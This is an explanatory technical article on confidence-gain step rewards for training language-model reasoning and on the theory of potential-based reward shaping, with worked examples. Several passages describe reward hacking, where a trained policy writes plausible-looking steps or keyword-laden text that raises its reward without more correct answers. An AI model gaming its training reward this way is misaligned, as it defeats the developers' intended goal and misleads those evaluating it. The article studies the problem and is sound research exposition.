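# Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Confidence-Gain Rewards for Language-Model Reasoning

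## What is a confidence-gain reward?

A confidence-gain reward is a training signal for language models that solve problems in written steps. After each step, the training program measures the probability that the model assigns to the known correct answer and rewards the step according to how much that probability has changed. Several research groups proposed versions of this signal in 2025 and 2026 to address a limitation of the outcome reward, the usual signal for problems with checkable answers. Under an outcome reward, the model writes a whole solution, and a program gives the solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

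That single number doesn't show which steps helped. A correct solution of twenty steps may contain one decisive idea, a lot of routine algebra and a detour or two, yet every step gets the same reward of 1. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) describes this as the credit assignment problem, in which a score given only at the last step cannot separate the contribution of one piece of text from that of another.

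An older remedy is the process reward model, a second model that scores each step for correctness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the dense feedback from such models helps on long solutions. It also says that labelling steps is expensive and that the models create a new opportunity for reward hacking, in which the policy learns to write steps that look plausible while its answers become less reliable. Confidence-gain rewards need neither the second model nor the step labels, because the scores come from a language model's own probabilities, but that alone does not rule out reward hacking.

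### Reasoning as a decision process

In reinforcement learning, a learner takes actions that move it between states, and it collects rewards along the way. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) applies this framework to written reasoning. The state is the prefix, which consists of the question and every step so far. The action is the next step, and the transition is deterministic because it only appends that step to the prefix. Here s_0 is the question alone, s_k is the prefix after k steps, and s_T is the prefix after the last step. Because the state is the entire prefix, two solutions that reach the same intermediate result in different words are in different states, and no solution returns to an earlier state.

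Ordinary text doesn't mark where a reasoning step ends, so each method needs a rule. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduces Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward, the plainest example of a confidence-gain reward. It starts a new step at a line break or after a full stop, and merges any fragment shorter than five tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) into the previous step. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Stepwise Marginal Information Gain (MIG), which instructs the model to number its steps with explicit markers and gives no step reward to a solution that breaks the format. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) cuts the text where the model is most uncertain about the next token, then drops some cuts to leave a fixed number of segments, eight for the smaller models.

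The policy is the rule by which the model chooses its next text, given the prefix. Training aims at a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. If r_k is the reward for step k, the return-to-go from that step is

G_k = r_k + γ r_(k+1) + γ² r_(k+2) + … + γ^(T−k) r_T

A late reward counts in full when γ = 1, but when γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds only about 0.35 to the return. When γ = 1 and the outcome reward R is the only reward, every step of a solution has the same return-to-go, R. The return-to-go therefore doesn't distinguish steps that helped from steps that didn't, which is the credit assignment problem.

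### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by sampling solutions, giving each piece of text a number called the advantage, and adjusting the model's parameters in proportion to that number. The adjustment makes text with a positive advantage more probable and text with a negative advantage less probable. The advantage is usually the return minus a baseline, a quantity that does not depend on the action taken. Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected update, and a sensible choice of baseline makes the updates less noisy than using the return alone.

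Earlier systems often trained a separate model to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the starting point for PACR, MIG and SHAPE alike, takes it from other answers to the same question. The program samples a group of solutions, and solution i receives the advantage

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two solutions in a group of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Yoon and colleagues use a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25. GRPO also clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the text, so moving the policy far in a single update brings little benefit.

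With either formula, every token in a solution gets the solution's advantage. If a model sets up a problem well but makes a mistake in the final multiplication, the update discourages the good set-up as strongly as the mistake. When all eight solutions earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy. *CIGPO* (2026), a method for models that read evidence over several turns, gives this as a reason to reward the intermediate turns as well.

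### The confidence probe

Wang and colleagues illustrate the measurement with a word problem. Justin has 14 dogs, Rico has 10 more than Justin, and Camden has three-quarters as many as Rico. How many legs do Camden's dogs have? The reference answer is 72.

The model first writes its complete solution. The program then copies the text through the end of step k, appends a short phrase that calls for an answer, and computes the probability of the reference answer. In PACR the phrase is, for example, `So the final answer is \boxed{`, which ends with the usual notation for a final result in mathematical text. The model generates nothing at this stage. Instead, the program feeds in the reference answer one token at a time, which is called teacher forcing, and records the probability that the model gave to each correct token before seeing it. If the tokenizer splits 72 into "7" and "2" and the model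 gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the reference-answer confidence p_k is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and its natural logarithm ℓ_k is −0.92.

Yoon and colleagues define the confidence gain of step k as the change in this logarithm:

C_k = ℓ_k − ℓ_(k−1) = log(p_k / p_(k−1))

The starting value ℓ_0 is computed from the question alone, before any reasoning steps. C_k is positive when the step makes the reference answer more probable and negative when the step makes it less probable. The table below applies the definition to a shortened solution of the dog problem, with probabilities chosen for illustration.

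| k | Text that step k adds | p_k | ℓ_k | C_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (question only) | 0.01 | −4.61 | |
| 1 | Rico has 14 + 10 = 24 dogs | 0.05 | −3.00 | +1.61 |
| 2 | Camden has ¾ × 24 = 18 dogs | 0.40 | −0.92 | +2.08 |
| 3 | Each dog has 4 legs | 0.75 | −0.29 | +0.63 |
| 4 | 18 × 4 = 72 | 0.98 | −0.02 | +0.27 |

If the second step had been "¾ × 24 = 16", the confidence might have dropped from 0.05 back to 0.01, a gain of −1.61. In the step-by-step version of PACR, C_k is the immediate reward of step k. For each step, the program adds up the discounted gains from that step onwards. It then rescales these sums within the group and combines them with the outcome advantage.

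Yoon and colleagues report that gains can differ considerably within a single solution. In one algebra problem, the step that introduced Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients, had a gain of +4.83, so it multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 125. The routine manipulation around it gained far less. Solutions with correct answers also had a larger share of positive-gain steps than solutions with wrong ones, and when GPT-5 judged pairs of steps, it tended to pick the higher-gain step as the more critical. This is reasonable evidence that gains carry information about reasoning. However, the solutions came from models that had not trained on the gains, and gains may stop tracking quality once they are used as a reward.

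The theoretical argument has a similar limit. The proof covers only a model that can see the correct answer while choosing its next step, and a model in training has to choose without it. If the model could see the answer, the expected gain of a step would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities for the next step with the answer in view and its probabilities without it. This divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ and is never negative, so on average these steps would not lower confidence.

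### Four quantities that share a name

"Confidence" stands for several different measurements in this literature, and a conclusion about one may not carry over to another.

PACR and MIG both use the log-probability of the reference answer. PACR sums the logarithms over all the answer's tokens, so a long answer tends to have a low value just because it is long. MIG divides the sum by the number of tokens, which would turn the −0.92 of the two-token example into −0.46. One variant of MIG also scores several equivalent forms of the answer, such as "1.6" and "8/5", and keeps the highest value. *CIGPO* takes the same kind of log difference from a frozen reference model, whose parameters stay fixed while the policy changes. *GeneralThinker* (2026) scores the reference answer only once, after the full reasoning, so it uses a confidence reward rather than a confidence-gain reward and does not distinguish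 between steps.

The plain probability p_k contains the same information as its logarithm, but the two rank the steps' gains differently. In the table, steps 2 and 3 each raise p_k by 0.35, but their log gains are 2.08 and 0.63. Step 1 raises p_k by only 0.04 but has the second-largest log gain, because logarithms measure ratios. A move from 0.01 to 0.05 counts as much as a move from 0.2 to 1. *A²TGPO* (2026), a method for models that act over several turns, uses changes in the probability itself, adjusted for the length of the answer. *SmartThinker* (2025) also uses the plain probability, but compares the complete solution with the same solution minus one step. The result depends on what the model wrote after that step, so it is not a difference between one state and the next.

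At each boundary between segments, Ai and colleagues make the model stop reasoning and sample eight answers, each with a cap on length (16 tokens, for instance). They use the fraction of correct answers instead of the probability of a fixed string. This fraction is always a multiple of one-eighth, and it counts a correct answer in any form the checker accepts. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) also rewards the change in average accuracy from one step to the next, but notes that accuracy often stays flat over many steps, so most of the rewards are zero.

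Wang and colleagues measured how closely log-probability tracks success rate on 225 intermediate states from 84 school-level arithmetic problems, sampling 32 continuations from each state. The rank correlation between ℓ_k and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer was 0.623, compared with 0.254 for the step's position in the solution. So ℓ_k predicts success rate much better than position does, but it is still a proxy, and of two states, the one with the higher log-probability can easily have the lower success rate.

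The last quantity is the model's certainty in its own answer, whatever that answer is. It needs no reference answer, and *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) classes rewards of this kind, such as self-certainty and self-confidence, as self-rewarding methods. This certainty can move in the opposite direction from p_k. A model that has just written "¾ × 24 = 16" may become nearly certain of 64 legs while the probability of the correct answer, 72, falls sharply. Wang and colleagues decline to substitute the generated answer for the reference answer because the score would then measure consistency with the model's own prediction, not progress towards the verified target.

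### A faster route or a different goal?

C_k is a difference between the values of two successive states. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that, under certain conditions, adding such differences to the rewards of a reinforcement learning task leaves the best policy unchanged. If confidence gains meet those conditions, rewarding them only helps the model reach the goal set by the outcome reward faster. If they don't, training may have a different goal, and the model may earn more reward without giving more correct answers.

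Researchers who work on these methods use the theorem in different ways. *TACO* (2026), a method for models that call external tools, uses it to justify rewarding changes in the correctness of a probed answer. On this view, the reward changes where credit goes and how fast it gets there, but not the optimum. *TACO* treats this as an argument that the idea is sound, not as a guarantee, because training under GRPO does not apply the reward in the form the theorem requires. Wang and colleagues show that MIG's reward is a difference of potentials, but explicitly do not claim that their full objective preserves the best policy. Ai and colleagues start from the theorem and deliberately depart from it, arguing that the original objective does not penalize long solutions.

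In the dog problem, a model could write all four steps of the table, raise the probability of 72 to 0.98, and then give 27 as its final answer. Every step would have a positive confidence gain, but the outcome reward would be zero.

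## Why does adding a difference of potentials leave the best policy unchanged?

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a task so that a learner gets feedback before it reaches the goal. Badly chosen extra rewards can teach it to do something else. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the first experiments in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem that addresses this problem. The agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected reward on part of every lap and lost none on the rest.

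*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the failure on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in one corner, the goal was in the opposite corner, and every move right or down earned an extra reward. Over 100 episodes the agent got worse at reaching the goal because it had found a loop that let it keep collecting the extra reward.

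Klassen's lecture simplifies the problem to four positions in a row, leading to a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. The table compares three reward schemes, with no discounting. In the second, every move to the right between positions earns an extra 3. In the third, the four positions are assigned the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal is also assigned 9, and the extra reward for a move is the change in that number.

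| Extra reward | Move right | Move left | One round trip | Straight to the goal | Ten round trips, then the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 | 77 |
| +3 for each move right | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 | 116 |
| Change in the number | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 | 86 |

With a flat bonus for moving right, each round trip back and forth gives a net reward of 1, so the learner does best by never reaching the goal. When the bonus is the change in potential, each move left subtracts what the move right added. A round trip then gives a net reward of -2, as in the original task. Both routes to the goal earn 9 more than before, so the straight route is still better by 20.

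### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Their theorem concerns Markov decision processes, which are tasks where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action, and not on how the learner got there. A potential Φ gives each state a number. The shaping reward for a move from state s to state s′ is

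F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task. The theorem says that every optimal policy for the task with the shaping reward is also optimal for the original task, and vice versa. Φ can be any function of the state, including one that has nothing to do with the goal.

The simplest way to see why is to add up the shaping rewards over a whole episode. Write Φ_k for the potential of state s_k. The shaping reward for step k is γΦ_k − Φ_(k−1), and the return multiplies it by γ^(k−1). For an episode of three steps, the sum is

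(γΦ_1 − Φ_0) + γ(γΦ_2 − Φ_1) + γ²(γΦ_3 − Φ_2) = γ³Φ_3 − Φ_0

Φ_1 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, each time multiplied by γ, so it cancels. Φ_2 cancels in the same way. This is telescoping, and for an episode of T steps it gives

shaped return = original return + γ^T Φ_T − Φ_0

Φ_0 is the potential of the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose. If Φ_T is zero, shaping therefore lowers the return of every episode from that state by the same amount, Φ_0.

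Adding a difference of potentials also leaves the gap in expected return between any two policies unchanged, so it preserves the ranking of all policies. This matters for language models because a network with a fixed number of parameters may not be able to represent the best possible policy, but the best policy it can represent is the same with and without shaping.

### The proof through action values

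The second proof shows what happens at a single decision, and it is the one that Klassen's lecture works through. Let Q*(s, a) be the optimal action value, the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits this return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and a′ is the next action. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average. Φ(s′) doesn't depend on a′, so it can move inside the maximum:

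Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The first three terms inside the average are the original reward plus the shaping reward, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. Under the usual conditions, a Bellman equation has only one solution, so this difference must be the optimal action value of the shaped task.

Shaping thus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same number, Φ(s). Suppose one next step in a solution has a value of 0.9, another has a value of 0.2, and the current state has a potential of 0.5. In the shaped task the values are 0.4 and −0.3, so the first step is still better by 0.7. The same shift applies to the action values of any policy, not just the optimal one, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original.

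### Two conditions: the discount factor and the ending

The potentials cancel only if the shaping reward and the return use the same γ. If a program uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward but discounts the return with a γ below 1, the sum adds Φ_1 at full weight but subtracts only γΦ_1. Part of Φ_1 remains, as does part of every later potential, so the total depends on which states the agent visits.

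The other condition concerns the term γ^T Φ_T. A policy influences Φ_T by influencing where an episode ends, and a difference in potential between two endings can outweigh a difference in reward. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, each one move away. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The current state has a potential of 0, so the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, respectively. The worse ending has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and about 110.

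This apparent counterexample to the theorem comes from stopping the episode early. If the process continued forever in its final state with no further task rewards, each extra step would have a shaping reward of γΦ_T − Φ_T, which is negative when Φ_T is positive and γ is below 1. With discounting, these rewards would add up to exactly −γ^T Φ_T and cancel the leftover term, but an episode that stops on reaching the final state doesn't include them.

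Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops. The last shaping reward is then −Φ_(T−1), which subtracts the potential built up along the way. In the row of four positions, setting the goal's potential to 0 instead of 9 reduces the reward for the final move from 100 to 91. The straight route then earns 97, the same as without shaping.

Leaving the shaping reward out of the last step, as Grześ proposed in earlier work, isn't enough. The sum then ends one step sooner and leaves γ^(T−1) Φ_(T−1), so the potential of the second-to-last state can distort the policy instead.

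The zero rule also applies to episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps, as in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025). It applies in the same way to a written solution that reaches a length limit, because the rewards stop at its last prefix.

When γ = 1, the terminal potential doesn't have to be zero. Grześ shows that any constant C works as long as all endings share it, since every return then rises by the same C. That is why a goal with the number 9 did no harm in the table. With discounting, only C = 0 is sure to leave the best policy unchanged for every episode length, because the leftover term γ^T C otherwise depends on the number of steps. If C = 10 and γ = 0.9, an episode of five steps gains about 5.9 and one of ten steps gains about 3.5, so the shaping favours short episodes.

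Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee also assumes the potential stays fixed over time. A model's confidence, however, changes as it trains.

### Are other extra rewards always unsafe?

The 1999 paper also proves a converse. If an extra reward is not a difference of potentials, there is some task in which adding it makes a suboptimal policy look best. Suppose two routes of equal length lead from the same state to the same state, and the extra rewards add up to 5 on route A and 3 on route B. If a task's own rewards favour B by 1, adding the extra rewards puts A ahead by 1. To rule this out for every task, the extra rewards must add up to the same total on both routes, as they do when the extra reward is a difference of potentials.

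The converse is about safety across all tasks, not in any particular one. The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so any action might lead from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) weakens that assumption by allowing some transitions to be impossible, as in a maze where an agent can't jump across the board. It requires only that, wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. The result covers discounted tasks that never end, and a task that does end can be modelled as one whose final state leads only to itself.

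For a single known task, other extra rewards can also leave the best policy unchanged. In the row of four positions, an additional penalty of 1 for each move left is not a difference of potentials, because the extra rewards over a round trip no longer add up to zero, but going straight to the goal is still best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A training method that departs from the potential form therefore loses the general guarantee, but its best policy may still be the same.

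### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is only about which policy is best, not how quickly a learner will find it or what the learner will have found when training stops.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does during learning. The result concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values Q(s, a) and corrects an entry after each move. One learner receives shaping rewards. Another receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. After a move from s to s′, the errors that the two learners correct are

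shaped: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

unshaped: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same expression with the terms in a different order. If both learners have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts and differ only by the Φ(s) that the second learner started with, which is the same for every action in a state. So any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values, such as picking the highest, behaves identically for both learners.

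On this account, a potential is a first guess at how good each state is. A good guess directs early exploration towards useful states, and later experience corrects a bad one. Wiewiora extends the result to related algorithms that learn action values from successive estimates. GRPO keeps no table of action values, so the equivalence does not directly apply to it, although the telescoping sum does.

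Ng and colleagues suggest using an estimate of each state's optimal value as its potential, and they report that a good estimate can substantially reduce learning time. If the potential equals the exact optimal value, an optimal action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the learner no longer needs to look ahead.

Even this ideal potential can fail in a limited run. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a grid of 25 by 25 squares and varied only the starting value of the table, so the best policy was the same in all four runs. With a starting value of 0.01, the agent learned fast and its performance settled. With 0 it also learned fast, but took many more steps to settle. With 1 or −1 it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. A value of 1 is too optimistic, because every untried action looks better than the optimal one and the agent has to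 try them all. With −1, which is too pessimistic, a mediocre action looks good once the agent has tried it, so the agent keeps repeating it.

The theorem also doesn't ensure that every step in the right direction gets a positive shaping reward. When γ is below 1 and the potential is positive, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is positive only if the potential rises by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9, a step from a potential of 0.75 must raise it by more than 0.083. Müller and Kudenko count such negative rewards as incorrect signals that can misdirect early exploration, although they cancel over the whole episode.

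According to a 2024 Brown University lecture, a terrible potential does limited damage because the optimal policy remains the same. This is true for a learner that eventually reaches the optimum. But language-model training stops after a set number of updates, so a potential that slows learning can make the final model worse.

### Why text is a special case

On a road or a grid, requiring the shaping reward to be a difference of potentials excludes some rewards. For example, a bicycle rewarded for riding towards the goal can ride in a full circle and return to its starting point with more reward than before. No potential that depends only on position can produce this gain, because its change around a closed loop is zero when γ = 1. The theorem therefore rules out this reward.

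With whole prefixes as states, text has no such loops, and only one path leads from the question to any given prefix. Take any rule that assigns a reward r_k to step k on the basis of the prefix and the new step. With γ = 1, define the potential of a prefix as the reward accumulated so far:

Φ(s_0) = 0 and Φ(s_k) = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k

This is a proper function of the state, because the prefix determines all the steps in it and therefore all their rewards. The difference between successive potentials is

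Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_(k−1)) = r_k

Every step reward on text is therefore a difference of potentials. This also holds when γ is below 1, if the potential is defined by Φ(s_k) = (Φ(s_(k−1)) + r_k)/γ.

Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for each step containing the word "therefore". This reward is a difference of potentials, exactly as the theorem requires, where the potential is the number of such steps so far. But over a complete solution the rewards add up to the final count. Since a correct answer adds only 1, a wrong solution with ten such steps scores 10, while a correct solution with two scores 3. The best policy is to write as many of these steps as the length limit allows. Similarly, if the bicycle's state recorded its entire route instead of its position, the reward for riding towards the goal would become a difference of potentials, but the agent would still do best by riding in circles.

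Jenner and colleagues describe an abstract case with the same structure. The states are the integers, and each move leads further from zero, so a learner that starts at zero goes either up forever or down forever. At most one path connects any two states, and every reward function is a difference of potentials. But a reward for going up still changes which direction is best. This happens because the task never ends and the potential can grow without limit, so the leftover term γ^T Φ_T need not shrink to zero. In a text that ends, the same term is the potential of the last prefix.

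With the "therefore" reward, suppose that steps 1, 3 and 4 of a four-step solution contain the word. The potentials are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the rewards add up to 3. Under the zero rule, the final potential is 0 instead of 3, so the last step earns 0 − 2 = −2 and the total is 0. Every other solution also totals 0, however often it uses the word, so the best policy is again the one with the highest outcome reward.

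For text, then, showing that a step reward is a difference of potentials doesn't establish whether it changes the best policy. With γ = 1, step rewards leave the ranking of policies unchanged if they add up to the same number for every complete solution to a question. If the totals differ, training has a second objective besides the outcome reward. Confidence gains are differences in the log confidence ℓ_k, whose final value ℓ_T is neither zero nor the same for every solution, so their totals differ.

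## What do per-step confidence gains add up to, and does the total change the goal?

Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in four steps. It sets up the right equation in the first step, drops a minus sign in the second, corrects the error in the third, and works out the result in the fourth. Before the first step, the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.10. After each successive step, the probability is 0.20, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90. The table shows the confidence gains and, for comparison, the changes in the plain probability.

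| k | p_k | ℓ_k | Gain C_k | Change in p_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −2.303 | | |
| 1 | 0.20 | −1.609 | +0.693 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −2.996 | −1.386 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.916 | +2.079 | +0.35 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.105 | +0.811 | +0.50 |
| Total | | | +2.197 | +0.80 |

With γ = 1, the gains telescope:

C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + C_4 = ℓ_4 − ℓ_0 = ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.197

The four steps made the correct answer nine times as probable, and the total gain is the logarithm of nine. Dropping the minus sign lowered the total by 1.386, but correcting it added the same amount back, so a solution that raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.90 without the error would have the same total. Jenner and colleagues compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the route.

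### What the cancelling requires

The way a program divides the text into steps affects the individual gains but not their total. If it treats steps 2 and 3 as a single step, that step has a gain of ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.693, and the three gains still add up to 2.197.

Other ways of combining the gains do depend on how the solution is cut into steps. Sparse-PACR, a second version of PACR from Yoon and colleagues, gives each solution one extra reward equal to the fraction of its steps with a positive gain. In the example, merging the two steps raises this fraction from 3/4 to 3/3, although the solution's text is unchanged. Dividing the total gain of 2.197 by the number of steps has a similar effect, giving 0.549 with four steps and 0.732 with three.

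The intermediate values cancel only if the confidence at the end of one step equals the confidence at the start of the next. The program therefore has to score the whole solution with the same model parameters, answer string and probe phrase. Suppose it measures the end of step 2 with one phrase and gets 0.05, then measures the start of step 3 with another phrase and gets 0.08. The gain of step 3 drops from 2.079 to 1.609, and the total from 2.197 to 1.727. The difference of 0.470 is ln(0.08/0.05), which comes from the change of phrase, not from the reasoning.

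The gains still telescope in the variant of MIG that keeps the highest score among equivalent answers, even if the best-scoring string changes from "1.6" after one step to "8/5" after the next. Each prefix has a single highest score, and the program uses it both as the end value of one step and as the start value of the next. Wang and colleagues use only one canonical answer in their main experiments. For a fixed string, MIG's division by the length of the answer only changes the scale. If the answer in the example had two tokens, the total would be 1.099 instead of 2.197.

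### The final confidence acts as a second outcome reward

Of the two values left in the total, ℓ_0 depends only on the question and is the same for every solution to it. The other, ℓ_T, depends on what the model wrote. If λ is the weight of the gains relative to the outcome reward R, the expected return is

E[R] + λE[ℓ_T] − λℓ_0

The last term doesn't affect the choice between policies, so the summed gains are equivalent to a second reward at the end, equal to the log-likelihood of the correct answer after all of the model's reasoning.

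*GeneralThinker* uses this kind of reward directly. It measures confidence inside the answer box that the model opened, whereas PACR appends its own phrase. If the two probes gave the same value, the two methods' total rewards would differ only by the constant ℓ_0.

The second reward can give a wrong answer a higher return than a right one. With λ = 0.5, the solution that ends at 0.90 gets 0.5 × 2.197 = 1.10 from its gains. One time in ten, the model samples a wrong answer after it, so the outcome reward is 0 and the return is 1.10. Another solution ends at 0.05, but the model happens to sample the right answer. Its outcome reward is 1 and its gains subtract 0.35, so its return is 0.65.

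This isn't necessarily a fault, because the first solution would usually lead to the correct answer and the second usually wouldn't. The reward therefore corrects for luck in the last few tokens. It may also change which policy is best, depending on how the rewards average out over many solutions.

### Fixing the final potential

Grześ's rule, which sets the potential to zero where an episode ends, restores exact invariance. In the example, the last step moves from a potential of −0.916 to 0 instead of −0.105, so it earns +0.916 instead of +0.811. The total becomes 2.303, which is −ℓ_0.

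Now suppose the fourth step ruins the solution and lowers the reference answer's probability to 0.01. The step's ordinary gain is −3.689, and the total is −2.303. Under the zero rule, the step's gain is +0.916, and the total is again 2.303. Every solution to the question has this total, whatever its length and however it ends, so the gains no longer favour one policy over another.

The rule sets the final potential to zero, which is the log of a probability of 1, so it treats every solution as if it had ended in certainty about the correct answer. The lower the probability of the correct answer before the last step, the larger that step's reward. If the probability was 0.001, the last step earns +6.908 regardless of its content, because its reward has to offset all the earlier losses.

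If the final potential is ℓ_0, which is also constant across solutions, every total is exactly zero, and the last step in the example earns −1.386. A program can also keep the measured gain for step 4 and correct the total by adding −ℓ_T when the model writes its final answer. In the example, this adds 0.105 to 2.197, which again gives 2.303.

PACR makes no such correction, so the final confidence remains in its return.

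### With plain probability, the objective survives

If the potential is p_k rather than log p_k, the changes in the example add up to 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The final value again remains in the sum, but here it can be harmless.

Suppose the model finishes its reasoning and then samples an answer from the same distribution that the probe measured. Suppose too that only one string counts as correct. The chance that the sampled answer is correct is then p_T by definition. Averaged over all the reasoning that the policy might write, this gives E[p_T] = E[R]. The expected return with weight λ is

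E[R] + λ(E[p_T] − p_0) = (1 + λ)E[R] − λp_0

Adding the confidence gains multiplies the original objective by 1 + λ and subtracts a constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same even though the final potential is not fixed.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses this equality as the basis for a training method called VeriFree. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer, with no answer checker or step rewards. This reward averages over all the answers the model might have sampled, so good reasoning no longer gets zero reward because the model happened to sample one wrong token in the answer.

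The gradient of this objective has two parts, both proportional to p_T. One makes the reasoning more probable, and the other trains the model to write the reference answer after that reasoning. GRPO treats rewards as fixed numbers, so a bonus of p_T supplies only the first part, while the outcome reward acts on both the reasoning and the answer. The bonus therefore strengthens the training of the reasoning relative to that of the answer. This changes the path that training takes but not the ranking of policies by expected return.

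The equality between E[p_T] and accuracy no longer holds when a checker accepts several forms of the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in checking answers, states the equivalence for a single correct answer and notes that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. Suppose the reference is "1.6" and the checker also accepts "8/5". One policy gives these answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so its accuracy is 0.9 but its p_T is only 0.5. Another gives 0.7 to "1.6" and nothing to "8/5", so its accuracy and p_T are both 0.7. The second policy has the higher return once λ is above 1. Adding the probabilities of all accepted strings would remove the discrepancy, but it would remain if only the highest were kept, as in MIG's variant.

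Some methods deliberately give up the equality. *RLPR* (2025) rewards the average of the answer's token probabilities because it found that their product, even after adjustment for length, varied a lot and was too sensitive to synonyms. If an answer has ten tokens, nine with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.01 because the model would have chosen a different word, the product is about 0.009 and its tenth root is 0.63, while the average is 0.89. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, on general questions with human-labelled answers, the average has a ROC-AUC of about 0.90, against 0.61 for a rule-based checker. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. But an average of token probabilities is not the probability of the answer, so a policy that maximises it need not maximise exact-match accuracy.

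### With logarithms, rare failures can dominate

The logarithm does not equal accuracy in this way, as two strategies for the same question illustrate. With strategy A, the model ends 80% of its solutions with a probability of 0.99 on the correct answer. In the other 20%, it is nearly certain of a wrong answer and gives the correct one only 0.001. With strategy B, it always ends with 0.60 on the correct answer. The table leaves out −λℓ_0, which is the same for both.

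| | Accuracy | Average ℓ_T | Return at λ = 0.1 | Return at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0.792 | −1.390 | 0.653 | 0.097 |
| Strategy B | 0.600 | −0.511 | 0.549 | 0.345 |

Strategy A is more accurate, but almost all of its average ℓ_T comes from the failures. The logarithm of 0.001 is −6.9, and one-fifth of that is −1.38. A leads by 0.192 in accuracy and B leads by 0.879 in average log confidence, so B has the higher return once λ exceeds 0.192/0.879, or about 0.22.

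That threshold depends heavily on how confident the model is in its wrong answers. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.01 in the failed solutions, B wins above λ = 0.46. If the probability is one in a million, B wins above 0.08. A's accuracy is nearly the same in all three cases, because an answer sampled after a failed solution is almost never correct at any of these probabilities.

Accuracy ranks policies by the ordinary average of p_T, while the log reward ranks them by the geometric average, which a few values near zero can lower sharply. The geometric average is 0.25 for A and 0.60 for B. The rankings conflict because the log reward takes the logarithm of each solution's confidence before averaging. Averaging first and then taking the logarithm would give −0.23 for A and −0.51 for B, so A would still rank higher.

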